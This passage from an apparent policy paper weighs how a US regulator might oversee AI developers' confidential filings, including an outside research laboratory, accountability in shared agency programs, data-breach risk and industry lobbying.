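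Pay is the main reason for the outside contract. New PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the maximum pay for most federal employees, and senior researchers earn at least five times that maximum. A contractor can pay more than the government, though probably not as much as AI companies. The proposal also says the contractor would attract researchers who want to publish, as companies increasingly keep their work secret. The chance to publish would help less with recruiting for a reporting program, because nobody could publish an analysis of a confidential filing.

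Recent centers of this kind took about 18 months to set up after they were first announced, so a laboratory that Commerce announced in June 2027 would open around the end of 2028. Until then, the regulator would need to borrow CAISI's engineers. Under the proposal, the laboratory would also support both export promotion and export controls, so it would need the same wall between filings and promotion as Commerce.

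The laboratory's advice would need some legal force. The statute could require the regulator to get the laboratory's written analysis before closing a doubtful filing or restricting a model, and to reply in writing if it disagreed. The laboratory would also need the right to see filings and to have the regulator put its questions to developers. Its staff should not own shares in AI developers. A multiyear budget would make it harder for officials to punish them for unwelcome advice.

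In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up a research center in San Antonio to help it review the Energy Department's plans for storing nuclear waste. It wanted experts who did not also work for the department whose application they would be checking. An AI regulator would have the same reason not to rely entirely on the Energy Department's laboratories, which are partners of the companies that would file reports.

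The federation acknowledges that these centers tend to expand beyond their original purpose and that agencies have sometimes renewed contracts without seriously considering alternatives. When the Energy Department tightened its supervision, people complained of micromanagement. Congress would have to decide how closely Commerce could supervise a laboratory that is supposed to point out Commerce's mistakes.

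### Blame, leaks and lobbying

Critics of shared programs worry that nobody would be answerable for a failure. Freeman and Rossi agree that agencies with a shared job can neglect it and blame each other. Shah (2018), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, adds that laws requiring coordination can obscure who in the executive branch is accountable and make agencies more independent of the president. Some members of Congress might welcome that independence after the events of 2026, but it would be limited here because the president can dismiss both secretaries.

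A regulator with a laboratory is least open to this objection, because one official makes every decision. In a joint program, the statute could assign each step to a named office and require a yearly count of the deadlines each department missed. The count would disclose nothing about the filings, but Congress could have used it to see whether Energy's reviewers or Commerce's lawyers were holding up the example company's notice.

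The secrecy objection is harder to answer. If each system that stores the filings has a 5 percent chance of a serious breach in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one is breached is nearly 10 percent with two systems and about 14 percent with three. Each additional person who can read the filings could also leak them. The best remedy is to keep one copy on one system and have the other agencies' staff log in to read it, without downloading anything. The exception is results that might contain nuclear secrets, which should go only to the Department of Energy.

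Companies might also seek help from whichever agency was friendlier. Freeman and Rossi cite reports that during the 2008 financial crisis, large banks asked the Treasury and the Federal Reserve to hold off a tougher regulator. An AI developer in the Genesis Mission could complain to Energy about Commerce's questions, and one in the export program could complain to Commerce about Energy's.

However, sharing can also make lobbying harder. If either department can question a company but both must agree to excuse it from answering, the company has to win over both. But if both must agree before either can ask a question, the company can block it by winning over just one. Even the first arrangement would not help if the president told both departments to leave a company alone.
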